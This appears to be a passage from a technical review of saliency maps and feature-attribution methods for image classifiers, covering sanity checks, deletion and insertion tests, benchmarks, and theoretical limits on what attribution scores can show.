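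Missing such evidence has practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues built a set of skin-lesion images in which every benign training example contained a coloured patch. They then trained networks with a penalty on the patch's score in the map for "benign". These networks correctly classified 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% of those with one, because they still treated the patch as evidence against "malignant". Also penalising the patch's score in the map for "malignant" raised the 17% to 43%, which is still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

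LIME, like Integrated Gradients, can't show that a decision depended on something missing from an image, because it hides parts of the image and never adds any. Neighbours of an image without green also lack green, but they lack countless other things too, so they don't show which absence mattered. An example from the other class is more useful. Comparing a 4 with a 9, for instance, shows the gap where the 4 has no ink.

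Decisions that rest on two features jointly expose the missing rule. For inputs that are on or off, the interaction between them is

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

The interaction between the two inputs, f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0), is 1 for x₁x₂, −1 for min(1, x₁ + x₂) and 0 for (x₁ + x₂)/2. It therefore distinguishes three functions that Integrated Gradients scores identically at (1, 1). XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is on, is the extreme case. At (1, 1), both Shapley values are 0, although switching off either input changes the output. The best linear proxy, with all four on/off combinations weighted equally, is the constant 0.5. Its R² of 0 at least shows the user that the proxy explains none of the variation in the output.

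In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tested 14 methods on networks that had learned combinations of AND, OR and XOR perfectly. They counted how often each method ranked an input needed for the answer below one of the irrelevant inputs in the dataset. Averaged over the datasets and balanced by class, the rate was 26% for Integrated Gradients (the best method on this measure), 45% for KernelSHAP and 46% for Grad-CAM. Tasks with XOR were generally difficult. Schwenke and Atzmueller recommend scores for pairs of inputs, but they expect XOR to be rare in photographs, where it would mean, for example, that a dog counts as evidence only when there is no cat.

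| The decision rests on | Saliency map | Local linear proxy | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture of the coat | Marks the coat | Gives the coat a weight; isolates texture only if some copies change texture alone | May share the texture, among other things |
| Absence of a green pixel | Usually marks what is present; a map on an image with green can reveal the effect | Reveals the effect only if some copies add green | Also lack green; a case from the other class shows the difference |
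| Two features jointly | Scores each feature separately | Gives two weights; a poor fit can reveal that something is missing | Have both features; cases with only one are needed for comparison |

### Adding concepts to a map

ConEx, the method of Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, tries to supply the missing content by attaching names to regions. A language model first lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill. A segmentation model finds these in the training images, and the program discards attributes that are too rare or cover too little of the object. For each remaining concept, it computes

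concept vector = average activations for segments with the concept − average activations for other segments

To explain a new image, the program weights the feature maps by this vector, which produces a map of where the network's activations resemble the concept. It multiplies this map by scores from layer-wise relevance propagation, so a region stands out only if it both resembles the concept and matters to the class. Finally, it blacks out each concept's region, records the relative fall in the class probability, and adds the concept maps together, weighting each by its fall.

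On ImageNet with a 50-layer ResNet, ConEx scored 59.1 in a test that restores the highest-scoring pixels, compared with 58.0 for the best competing method. In the test that deletes those pixels, where lower is better, it scored 8.5 against 9.5. ConEx cannot yet produce such maps for vision transformers, because their patch vectors mix information from the whole image.

These tests are better evidence for the locations than for the concept names attached to them. Blacking out a yellow beak shows that the region matters, but the network might depend on the beak's shape and ignore its colour. Recolouring the beak would test this. The method also uses only concepts associated with the class and adds their maps together, so it does not address absent features or interactions between concepts.

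Naming what a highlighted region contains may also fail to explain why a network chose one class over another. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) shows image crops for the six concepts that most supported "Alaskan malamute" in a ResNet, and six more for "Siberian husky". The two sets looked too similar to explain the network's choice between the breeds. Pasting a person into the corner of sixty images was more informative, as it lowered the average probability of "Siberian husky" from 0.377 to 0.265, level with "Alaskan malamute".

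Another approach uses examples to help explain why a highlighted region matters. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) draws saliency maps on the training images that most influenced a prediction, so a user can compare the highlighted regions with the query image. This narrows down what the images have in common, but the user still has to name the shared feature.

### When a location is enough

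Philosophers of science disagree about whether an explanation must include the mechanism. On Bas van Fraassen's pragmatic theory, which *Explanation from Specification* (2020) applies to machine learning, an explanation answers a question about why one thing happened rather than the alternatives, such as why a model gave this output and not another. Schuster and Boge also hold that no single kind of explanation is best for every purpose. Someone debugging a model needs more detail than someone deciding whether to trust one prediction.

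Defenders of saliency maps can therefore reply to Rudin that location is sometimes all the explanation a user needs. If the question is whether the network used the animal or the background, the location answers it, and the user does not need to know how the network combined the pixels. But location does not explain why the network chose husky over malamute when the evidence for both breeds lies on the same face.

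Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, goes further and proposes to relax the requirement that explanations be true, judging them instead by the understanding they provide. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) warns that a wildly inaccurate or deceptive explanation may still be useful to someone. We can defend saliency maps without relaxing the requirement. The claim that a network used the background leaves out a great deal, but it can still be true, and an experiment that replaces the background can test it. The further claim that the network recognised the snow comes from the viewer, not from the map.

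## Testing whether a map reflects the model

A convincing heatmap over the animal in a photograph could have come from a procedure that never used the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and has no access to the classifier or its training data. Its output looked very similar to several saliency maps for Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Edge maps can look convincing because an object's outline contains many edges and is also where viewers expect the evidence to be.

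Visual inspection can also lead people to reject a correct map. A map that marks the snow behind a husky looks wrong, but it is correct if the network relied on the snow. Tests of faithfulness therefore change the network, its training labels or the image, and measure the effect on the map or the output.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. In the parameter test, one computes a map for a trained network, replaces the network's weights with random values, and computes the map again for the same image. A map that depends on what the network learned should change substantially. The researchers randomised the layers cumulatively, from the output layer down to the first, and also one at a time with the others intact.

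In the label test, researchers shuffle the labels of the training images and train the same architecture on the shuffled data. Adebayo and colleagues trained the network until its output matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of these images. It could do so only by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. If the map of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map could not explain how the network connects scans with diagnoses.

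They ran the parameter test on Inception v3 and on two smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, which they trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing photographs. The label test used only the smaller networks. To compare maps, they used three kinds of measure:

- Spearman's rank correlation, which is high if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance. They computed it both with and without the signs of the scores.
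- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the average, the variation and the pattern of scores in matching patches.
- The correlation between the directions of the edges in the two maps.

Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same whichever weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the network, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by Grad-CAM's. Guided backpropagation's maps did change when the network was trained on shuffled labels, but most of the digit still had positive scores.

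Integrated Gradients and gradient × input had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after many layers of Inception v3 were randomized, and the rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when computed on absolute scores. When computed on signed scores, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input, so even a random gradient produces a map that shows the input's shape.

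Convolution can also produce outlines without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine surrounding units are active. In a uniform area, all nine are in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, only some are active, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter is random.

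### Signs, black pixels and the choice of task

An earlier paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that trained and random networks produce similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, replied that for Integrated Gradients on MNIST, the similarity came from how the group compared the maps. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline they score zero for any network. Rank correlation counts these shared zeros as agreement. If the same 80% of pixels score zero in both maps, the rank correlation between the absolute scores will be about 0.98 even if the scores of the other 20% are unrelated.

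When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomized. Two random vectors multiplied by the same image have a correlation of 0.42, so the remaining similarity came from the image. When they kept the signs and included all the pixels, the correlation fell to zero. Integrated Gradients scores therefore depend on the weights, but a heatmap of their absolute values can hide this. Sundararajan and Taly acknowledge that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers, and do not claim to have shown that the maps are trustworthy.

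Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of task. The digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so a trained network should respond to it, and a random network may too. Two similar maps could therefore both be correct. Yona and Greenfeld call this confounding, because the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test it on. They designed tasks in which the correct map for a trained network should differ from the map for a random one.

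In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the images and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. In a third, they placed two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon. Only one photograph in each pair, here the espresso, determined the label. After further training on such pairs, an 18-layer ResNet reached about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation passed the parameter test on all three tasks. In the published examples from the third task, it marked only the espresso for the ResNet after the further training, but marked both photographs for the ResNet before that training and for a random network.

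These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. They do not show that its maps depend on the class, because Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks rather than different classes in one network. Selvaraju and colleagues reported nearly identical guided maps for a cat and a dog in the same photograph, and this is still a problem. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude, more broadly, that if both ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation pass the test, it gives no reason to prefer either.

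The test's result also depends on the network's architecture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the parameter test on three networks that draw boxes around objects and name them. They rated the changes in the maps by eye on 15 images. Guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients both scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, but they scored 1 and 5 on Faster R-CNN. Guided backpropagation changes the gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so on that network the method gives the ordinary gradient.

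### What survives when the top layers are random

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the parameter test's ranking of methods conflicts with that of another test, though the rankings should be similar if both tests measure faithfulness. In the other test, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image, one after another, with blurred copies and recorded how far the prediction fell. Across three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly outperformed gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. In the parameter test, guided backpropagation did worse than all three.

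Part of the explanation is that noise improves a method's result in the parameter test. For a patch of two maps A and B, SSIM is

(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is the mean score in the patch, σ² the variance, σ_AB the covariance between the maps, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the maps are independent noise, the covariance is about zero and the second fraction is small. The low similarity then looks like evidence that the method depends on the weights, although the maps contain no information at all. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so they benefit from this.

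The order of randomisation also limits how much a faithful map can change. When only the top layers are randomised, the lower layers keep their trained weights. If those lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation.

Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a unit with random weights receives a positive total from a group of equally strong activations. Binder and colleagues proved that an equally large group of activations, each a tenth as strong, has only about a 3% chance of contributing at least as much. Networks such as ResNet also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a 34-layer ResNet, the new logits correlated strongly with the old ones. The LRP maps barely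 changed, which was correct because the network's behaviour had barely changed.

They accept that a map should respond to changes in the weights, but they recommend using the test only to check whether a map responds at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One revision averages each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them and randomises the layers from the bottom up. This made gradient maps and SmoothGrad look considerably less sensitive to the weights, but hardly affected guided backpropagation. Another revision replaces the similarity measure with entropy, which is higher when a map's scores spread more evenly over many different values. It randomises every layer and computes

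(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

If the entropy rises from 2 to 2.5, for example, the score is 0.25. The reasoning is that a map of an untrained network should contain less information and so have higher entropy. Guided backpropagation ranked above gradients and SmoothGrad on this measure, reversing the 2018 result.

Hedström and colleagues disturbed the images or weights, checked whether the test results responded appropriately, and found the revised tests generally more reliable than the original. But no saliency method was best across their four combinations of network and dataset, and in some combinations a map of random numbers ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP. The maps from every method they tested, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree, so every method passes if the test is treated as yes-or-no. Sarpong and Commey fairly describe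 the randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient.

Researchers still run the parameter test, but in different ways. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three layers of VGG-16, whereas *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of work by Binder and colleagues. The result can depend on the measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a vision transformer's built-in map and the map from a fully randomised copy had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests almost no change, but the top tenth of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative scores.

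### Deletion and insertion curves

Most other tests leave the network unchanged and alter the image. For a deletion curve, a program ranks the pixels or patches by score, removes them from highest to lowest and records the class probability after each step. If the map gives its highest scores to the parts of the image the network relies on, the probability falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the patches in the same order, so a large area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both curves in their work on RISE.

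The function min(1, x₁ + x₂) shows why researchers need both. Suppose an image has four patches, containing a beak, a wing, sky and grass, and the network gives the full score if it detects the beak or the wing.

| Order of importance in the map | Output during deletion | Area | Output during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak, wing, sky, grass | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |
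| Beak, sky, grass, wing | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.875 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |
| Sky, grass, beak, wing | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.875 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.375 |

A map that ranks the beak first and the wing last gets the best possible insertion score and the worst possible deletion score. The beak alone is enough for the network's decision, but removing it does not change that decision while the wing remains. This map would score no better on deletion than one that ranks the sky and grass first.

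Both curves depend only on the order of the scores. Scores of 100, 3, 2 and 1 produce the same curves as scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, so a good result is not evidence that one patch is thirty times more important than another.

### ROAR and ROAD

The main objection to both curves is that, whatever the removal method, the probability may fall only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data.

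In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, fills the gaps with a constant colour and trains a new network on the altered training images. Because the new network is trained on images with such gaps, the altered test images should no longer be unlike its training data. If it is still accurate, the removed pixels were not essential to the task. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, recount that several attribution methods performed about as well as a random ranking in this test.

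But ROAR tests a different network from the one being explained. If the original network used only a bird's beak, a faithful map would mark the beak. A new network trained on images without the beak could learn to use the wing and still be accurate, so the faithful map would fail the test. The filled pixels can also reveal the class. If a map traces the outline of a dog, the new network can learn to recognise the dog-shaped gaps.

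ROAD ("remove and debias"), proposed by Yao Rong and colleagues in 2022, addresses both problems. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and a little noise, which makes the shape of the gap harder to detect. The image also stays closer to the training data, so ROAD can test the original network without retraining it. But it does not restore what a real photograph would show behind the removed object, and large gaps become smooth blurs.

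### Several rankings for one breast MRI classifier

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much such choices matter for a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They had 1,022 single-breast scans and used 116 for testing. The classifier was right on 57% of the test scans. They removed patches in four ways: filling them with an extremely dark value, an extremely bright value or the darkest value in the scan, or masking them inside the transformer so that no other patch could attend to them.

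The table gives areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that multiplies activations and gradients position by position instead of averaging the gradients first. Gradient Attention Rollout adds gradients to attention rollout so that the map depends on the class.

| Method | Dark fill | Bright fill | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
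| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With the dark fill, the best method barely beats a random order, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, every method in the table does much better than random. The dark and bright fills lie outside the range of intensities in the test scans, so they probably lowered the classifier's confidence wherever they appeared. Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because it removes a patch without introducing a strange value and separates the methods more clearly. Clearer separation does not prove that the resulting ranking is right.

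The top-ranked method also changes with the fill, but the confidence intervals for Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout overlap, so the study does not establish which is better. With attention masking, Grad-CAM does better on insertion and Gradient Attention Rollout does better on the first 30% of deletions.

Whether a map depends on the class makes a larger difference. Raw attention and attention rollout produce one map for all classes, whereas Grad-CAM can use the class whose probability the test measures. To compare them on equal terms, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the maps of each class-specific method over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, the worst of the eight methods compared, while attention from the last layer scored 0.407. They conclude that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from knowing the class. However, the averaged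 versions also use absolute gradients, so the loss of signs may explain some of the increase.

Poolpol and colleagues list two further choices that can affect the results, but they did not vary them. One is whether to track the probability of the predicted class or the true class, which differ for 43% of their test scans. The other is patch size, which also matters for occlusion maps. Large patches average away fine detail in the map. Binder and colleagues tried two sizes, 8 and 15 pixels, and guided backpropagation and LRP performed best at both.

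### Planted ground truth

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building images in which they already know where the evidence is. Yona and Greenfeld's pairs of photographs are one example, since only one photograph in each pair determines the label.

CLEVR-XAI, by Arras, Osman and Samek, uses computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with questions such as "What colour is the small cube?" The program that draws a scene records which pixels belong to the cube. If the network answers correctly, a good map should concentrate its scores on those pixels. A map with 80% of its score on the cube is better than one with 30%.

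This ground truth describes the task, so it applies to the network only if the network solved the task as intended. A network could find the colour by a shortcut the designers overlooked, and a faithful map of that shortcut would score badly. High accuracy on scenes without obvious shortcuts makes this less likely.

Researchers can test the network itself with FunnyBirds, the set of computer-generated birds that ConEx used. They can redraw the same bird without its beak, leaving no blank patch, and record how much the class score falls. They then compare the fall for each part with the map's score for that part. Like occlusion, the test misses redundant evidence if it removes only one part at a time. Artificial scenes are also much simpler than photographs, so a method that does well on them may not do well elsewhere.

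### Thirteen methods on eight networks

In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (August 2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues benchmarked 13 methods on 1,000 real photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines. They ran the methods on a 50-layer ResNet and seven transformers of different designs, though two attention-based methods could run on only one of the transformers.

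Their simplest measure of localisation, the pointing game, counts how often a map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object. The boxes are large and usually central, so a random pixel falls inside one 61% of the time. A stricter measure is the share of a map's total score that lies within the object's exact outline, which is 0.18 for a random map. The table compares Grad-CAM with VarGrad, which scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies across noisy copies of the image.

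| Network | Grad-CAM, peak in box | Grad-CAM, share in outline | VarGrad, peak in box | VarGrad, share in outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
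| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM's three perfect scores in the pointing game came from maps with only 51% to 60% of their total saliency on the object. The pointing game saturates because any compact map that peaks near the centre of the image will nearly always hit the box. On the ResNet, eight of the eleven applicable methods scored at least 0.92. The share of saliency on the object is a stricter measure. On it, VarGrad equals or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks, and none of the six methods the researchers scored this way exceeds 0.60.

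Pointing-game rankings differed considerably between networks. The average rank correlation between two networks was 0.35, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, and the correlation between the ResNet and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17. Only one of the eight networks is purely convolutional, so most of the pairs in the average consist of two transformers. A ranking from one transformer is therefore not a reliable guide to the ranking on another.

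Nishankar and colleagues trace Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT to its linear attention, which mixes information across the whole image with less computation than standard attention. EfficientViT's final activations varied about half as much from place to place as Swin-B's, and Grad-CAM's peak often landed away from the object. The networks in the benchmark also range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so the differences in their results may not all come from their design.

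These measures assess localisation, so a faithful map of a network that relied on snow would score badly on all of them. The benchmark's main direct test of faithfulness, called faithfulness correlation, was uninformative. It alters a set of pixels, records the change in the output, and checks over many sets whether larger changes go with higher total saliency scores for the altered pixels. The average correlations for all methods and networks lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no evidence of any difference between the methods (p = 0.57). Nishankar and colleagues limit this conclusion to their settings, which altered 224 pixels at a time in 20 runs per image. Because 224 pixels is less than half a percent of the image, the output may hardly have changed. They also took absolute values of all scores first, which counts evidence against a class as evidence for it.

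### Checking proxies and twins

Faithfulness correlation resembles a test of fidelity for a linear proxy, since both compare predicted changes in the output with actual ones. But correlation is a looser test. For min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of 0.5. These scores predict that the output will fall by 0.5 if either input alone is set to 0, and by 1 if both are. The actual falls are 0, 0 and 1. The correlation is 1, although two of the three predictions are wrong by 0.5. A fidelity measure based on the size of the errors, such as R², would be below 1.

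| Explanation | Usual check | What the check compares | What a perfect result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Deletion and insertion | The order of the scores with the network's output on altered images | Whether the sizes of the scores mean anything |
| Proxy model | Fidelity | The proxy's outputs with the network's on a stated set of inputs | Whether both reach their outputs in the same way |
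| Twin system | Agreement | The label from the retrieved cases with the network's label | Whether the cases are relevant to the decision |

A global proxy or a twin can be tested on unaltered inputs, which avoids the objection to masked images. The objection still applies to LIME and KernelSHAP on photographs, because they measure fidelity on copies with hidden segments. A LIME proxy could match the network closely on these copies and still reveal mainly how the network reacts to grey patches.

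Measuring fidelity also partly checks what the parameter test checks. If someone randomises a network's weights but keeps the old proxy, the two will usually stop agreeing, and the fidelity score will drop. An edge detector has no fidelity score, because it makes no predictions.

A twin can often agree with the network without reflecting how the network reaches its decisions. In Kenny and Keane's tests on tabular data, even the unweighted search agreed with the network on 91% of test cases, mostly because both were usually right. That search is a baseline for twins, as the edge detector is for saliency maps, so a twin's agreement should be judged by how far it exceeds 91%. A parameter test for twins would also be easy to run. It would involve randomising the network, recomputing the contributions, and checking whether the misread 6 still retrieves the same three zeros.

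## What can and cannot be inferred from a map

Even in a faithful map, a positive score from Integrated Gradients or Shapley values does not necessarily mean that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a score near zero does not necessarily mean that changing the feature would do nothing, though people often make both inferences. Different maps also do not prove that two networks decide differently, since networks that give identical probabilities for every image can have very different maps.

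### A negative score where the output is rising

A model with one input is enough to show the problem:

f(x) = 0.8x² − x

At x = 1 the output is −0.2, and at the baseline x = −0.8 it is 1.312. There is only one feature, so every complete method gives it a score equal to the whole difference, −0.2 − 1.312 ≈ −1.51. The slope at x = 1 is 1.6 − 1 = +0.6, and raising x to 1.1 raises the output to about −0.13, so we can't infer from the negative score that a higher x would lower the output.

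The score correctly compares the output at 1 with the output at −0.8, but it measures only the net change. Between those points, the function falls to a minimum at x = 0.625 and then starts to rise. The straight line −0.84x + 0.64 passes through the same two points, so it gets the same score, but it falls the whole way. A reader cannot tell from the score alone which of the two functions produced it.

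### Why no test on the scores beats guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that rich classes of models always contain such pairs. They treat reading a map as a statistical test. A user wants to know how the output responds when one feature varies within a distance δ of its current value, for instance whether it rises or falls. The user sees only the attribution and must choose, at random if necessary. The true positive rate is the probability of choosing "rises" for whichever rising model makes that choice least likely. The true negative rate is the probability of choosing "falls" for whichever falling model makes that choice least likely. For any such test,

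true positive rate ≤ 1 − true negative rate

A coin toss that ignores the map gives 0.5 for both rates, which already reaches this limit. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours, such as "changes" and "stays flat".

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and the usual form of Shapley values. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. The theorem also requires that the baseline include values outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, as a black image normally does, and that the class of models include functions that behave in either way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of modest size can represent such functions.

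The proof constructs a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen score. The function follows the chosen behaviour within δ of the input and continues as a straight line beyond it. By completeness, the feature's score is the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline. Tilting the outer line changes that average but not the behaviour near the input, so some tilt produces the chosen score. A rising model and a falling model can therefore both have a score of 0. A test that uses only the score cannot distinguish them, so any increase in one rate lowers the other by at least as much. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

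The no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues shows only that a proxy fails in some neighbourhood, possibly a distant one. Here the failure is in the neighbourhood the user asked about.

Bilodeau and colleagues point to a 2021 study of cancer trials as an example of the risk. In it, Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. The theorem concerns features with a range of values, so it does not cover eligibility criteria, which a trial either applies or does not. But the inference can fail for on/off features too, as the zero Shapley values for XOR showed.

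### How often the inference fails

The theorem describes the worst case, and training may rarely produce such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also look at averages. They consider functions of the form axⁿ − x at x = 1, drawing a from a standard normal distribution, and conclude that the score has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time if the baseline average of xⁿ lies between 1/2 and 1. However, their proof drops the baseline average of x itself, and the failure rate depends heavily on that average. With n = 2, baselines of −0.8 and +0.8 both meet the stated condition, but the sign is wrong for about 31% of the functions with the first and only about 2% with the second.

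Their experiments used five tabular datasets (on wine, credit, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starts and explained 20 test examples. To find the right answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output.

In the recourse task, the question was whether increasing the feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, which a rejected loan applicant might want to know. In the spurious-feature task, the question was whether the output was unusually responsive to the feature, as one might ask about a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues tried to predict the answers from the attributions, using 40 cut-off scores.

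Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The input gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, probably because the networks were simple enough for local slopes to be informative. On the images, every method performed about as well as guessing.

The image results are strong evidence against interpreting the scores of single pixels, because each "feature" was one pixel and the researchers sampled ten per image. They are weaker evidence against interpreting a bright region, which people do more often but these tasks did not test. LIME was also at a disadvantage because this version added noise to the pixels instead of hiding segments, and fitted at least 784 weights to 100 noisy copies.

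### What gradients and direct queries can answer

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that gradients can be used to answer questions about sufficiently small changes to the input. How small depends on the function. Answering three different questions about 0.8x² − x at x = 1 requires three different kinds of evidence.

| Question | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How does the output compare with the output at −0.8? | Complete attribution | It is 1.51 lower |
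| What would a very small increase in x do? | Gradient | Raise the output, at a rate of 0.6 |
| What would lowering x to 0.2 do? | Running the model at 0.2 | Raise the output by 0.03 |

For the last question, the gradient predicts a fall of 0.48, which is wrong. Using a gradient at any distance from the input requires knowing how quickly the slope can change. If we knew that the second derivative of this function never exceeds 1.6, we could conclude that the slope stays positive for at least 0.6/1.6 = 0.375 on either side, which is the distance to the minimum at 0.625.

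Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) generalize this requirement in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with all the functions in a class that match the model's output at the input, then keep only those that would also receive the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original, measuring complexity by how well a set's functions can fit random labels. Gradients are not informative about differentiable functions in general, because a tiny local change can give a function any slope at one point without affecting its values elsewhere. Gradients become informative if the functions have small enough slopes and curvature.

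Günther and colleagues conclude that without such background knowledge, local explanations of complex models provide no tangible information. That is too strong, since a gradient still gives the slope at the input, which can answer a user's narrow question. But their conclusion does mean that a map needs a stated range of validity before anyone can apply it to other inputs. They suggest that developers disclose limits on how sharply the model can vary, or show that an explanation holds throughout a region.

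A more direct solution is to define the question and run the model to answer it. For example, to find out whether a feature affects the output, one can try random values of the feature and see whether the output changes. This works if the output cannot change faster than some known rate, because any noticeable change then extends over an interval wide enough for random queries to hit. A few queries are enough for one feature. When ten pixels of a watermark are varied together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 queries would detect over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the pixels moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so a map may still be useful for choosing which features to query.

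### The same probabilities with different logit maps

Softmax allows two networks with identical probabilities to have different logit maps. If one adds the same quantity g(x) to every logit, the probability of class c becomes

exp(S_c + g) / Σ exp(S_k + g) = exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S_k)

because the factor exp(g) cancels. The gradient of the logit, however, changes from ∇S_c to ∇S_c + ∇g. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that since g can be any function of the image, one can give a logit's gradient map any appearance without changing a single decision.

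For the misread 4, the logits were 6 for the class 9, 5 for the class 4 and 0 for the rest. The top-left pixel has a brightness of 0.5. If we add ten times that brightness to every logit, the logits become 11, 10 and 5, and the probabilities remain 72% for 9 and 27% for 4. But the gradient of every logit at that pixel rises by 10, and its Integrated Gradients score with a black baseline rises by 5, so the corner now stands out in the map for every digit.

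In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) made a change of this kind to a pretrained VGG19. Grad-CAM maps of the logits then highlighted an irrelevant corner of the image, whichever class they were meant to explain. Maps of the probabilities stayed the same. Further training would not undo the change, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities.

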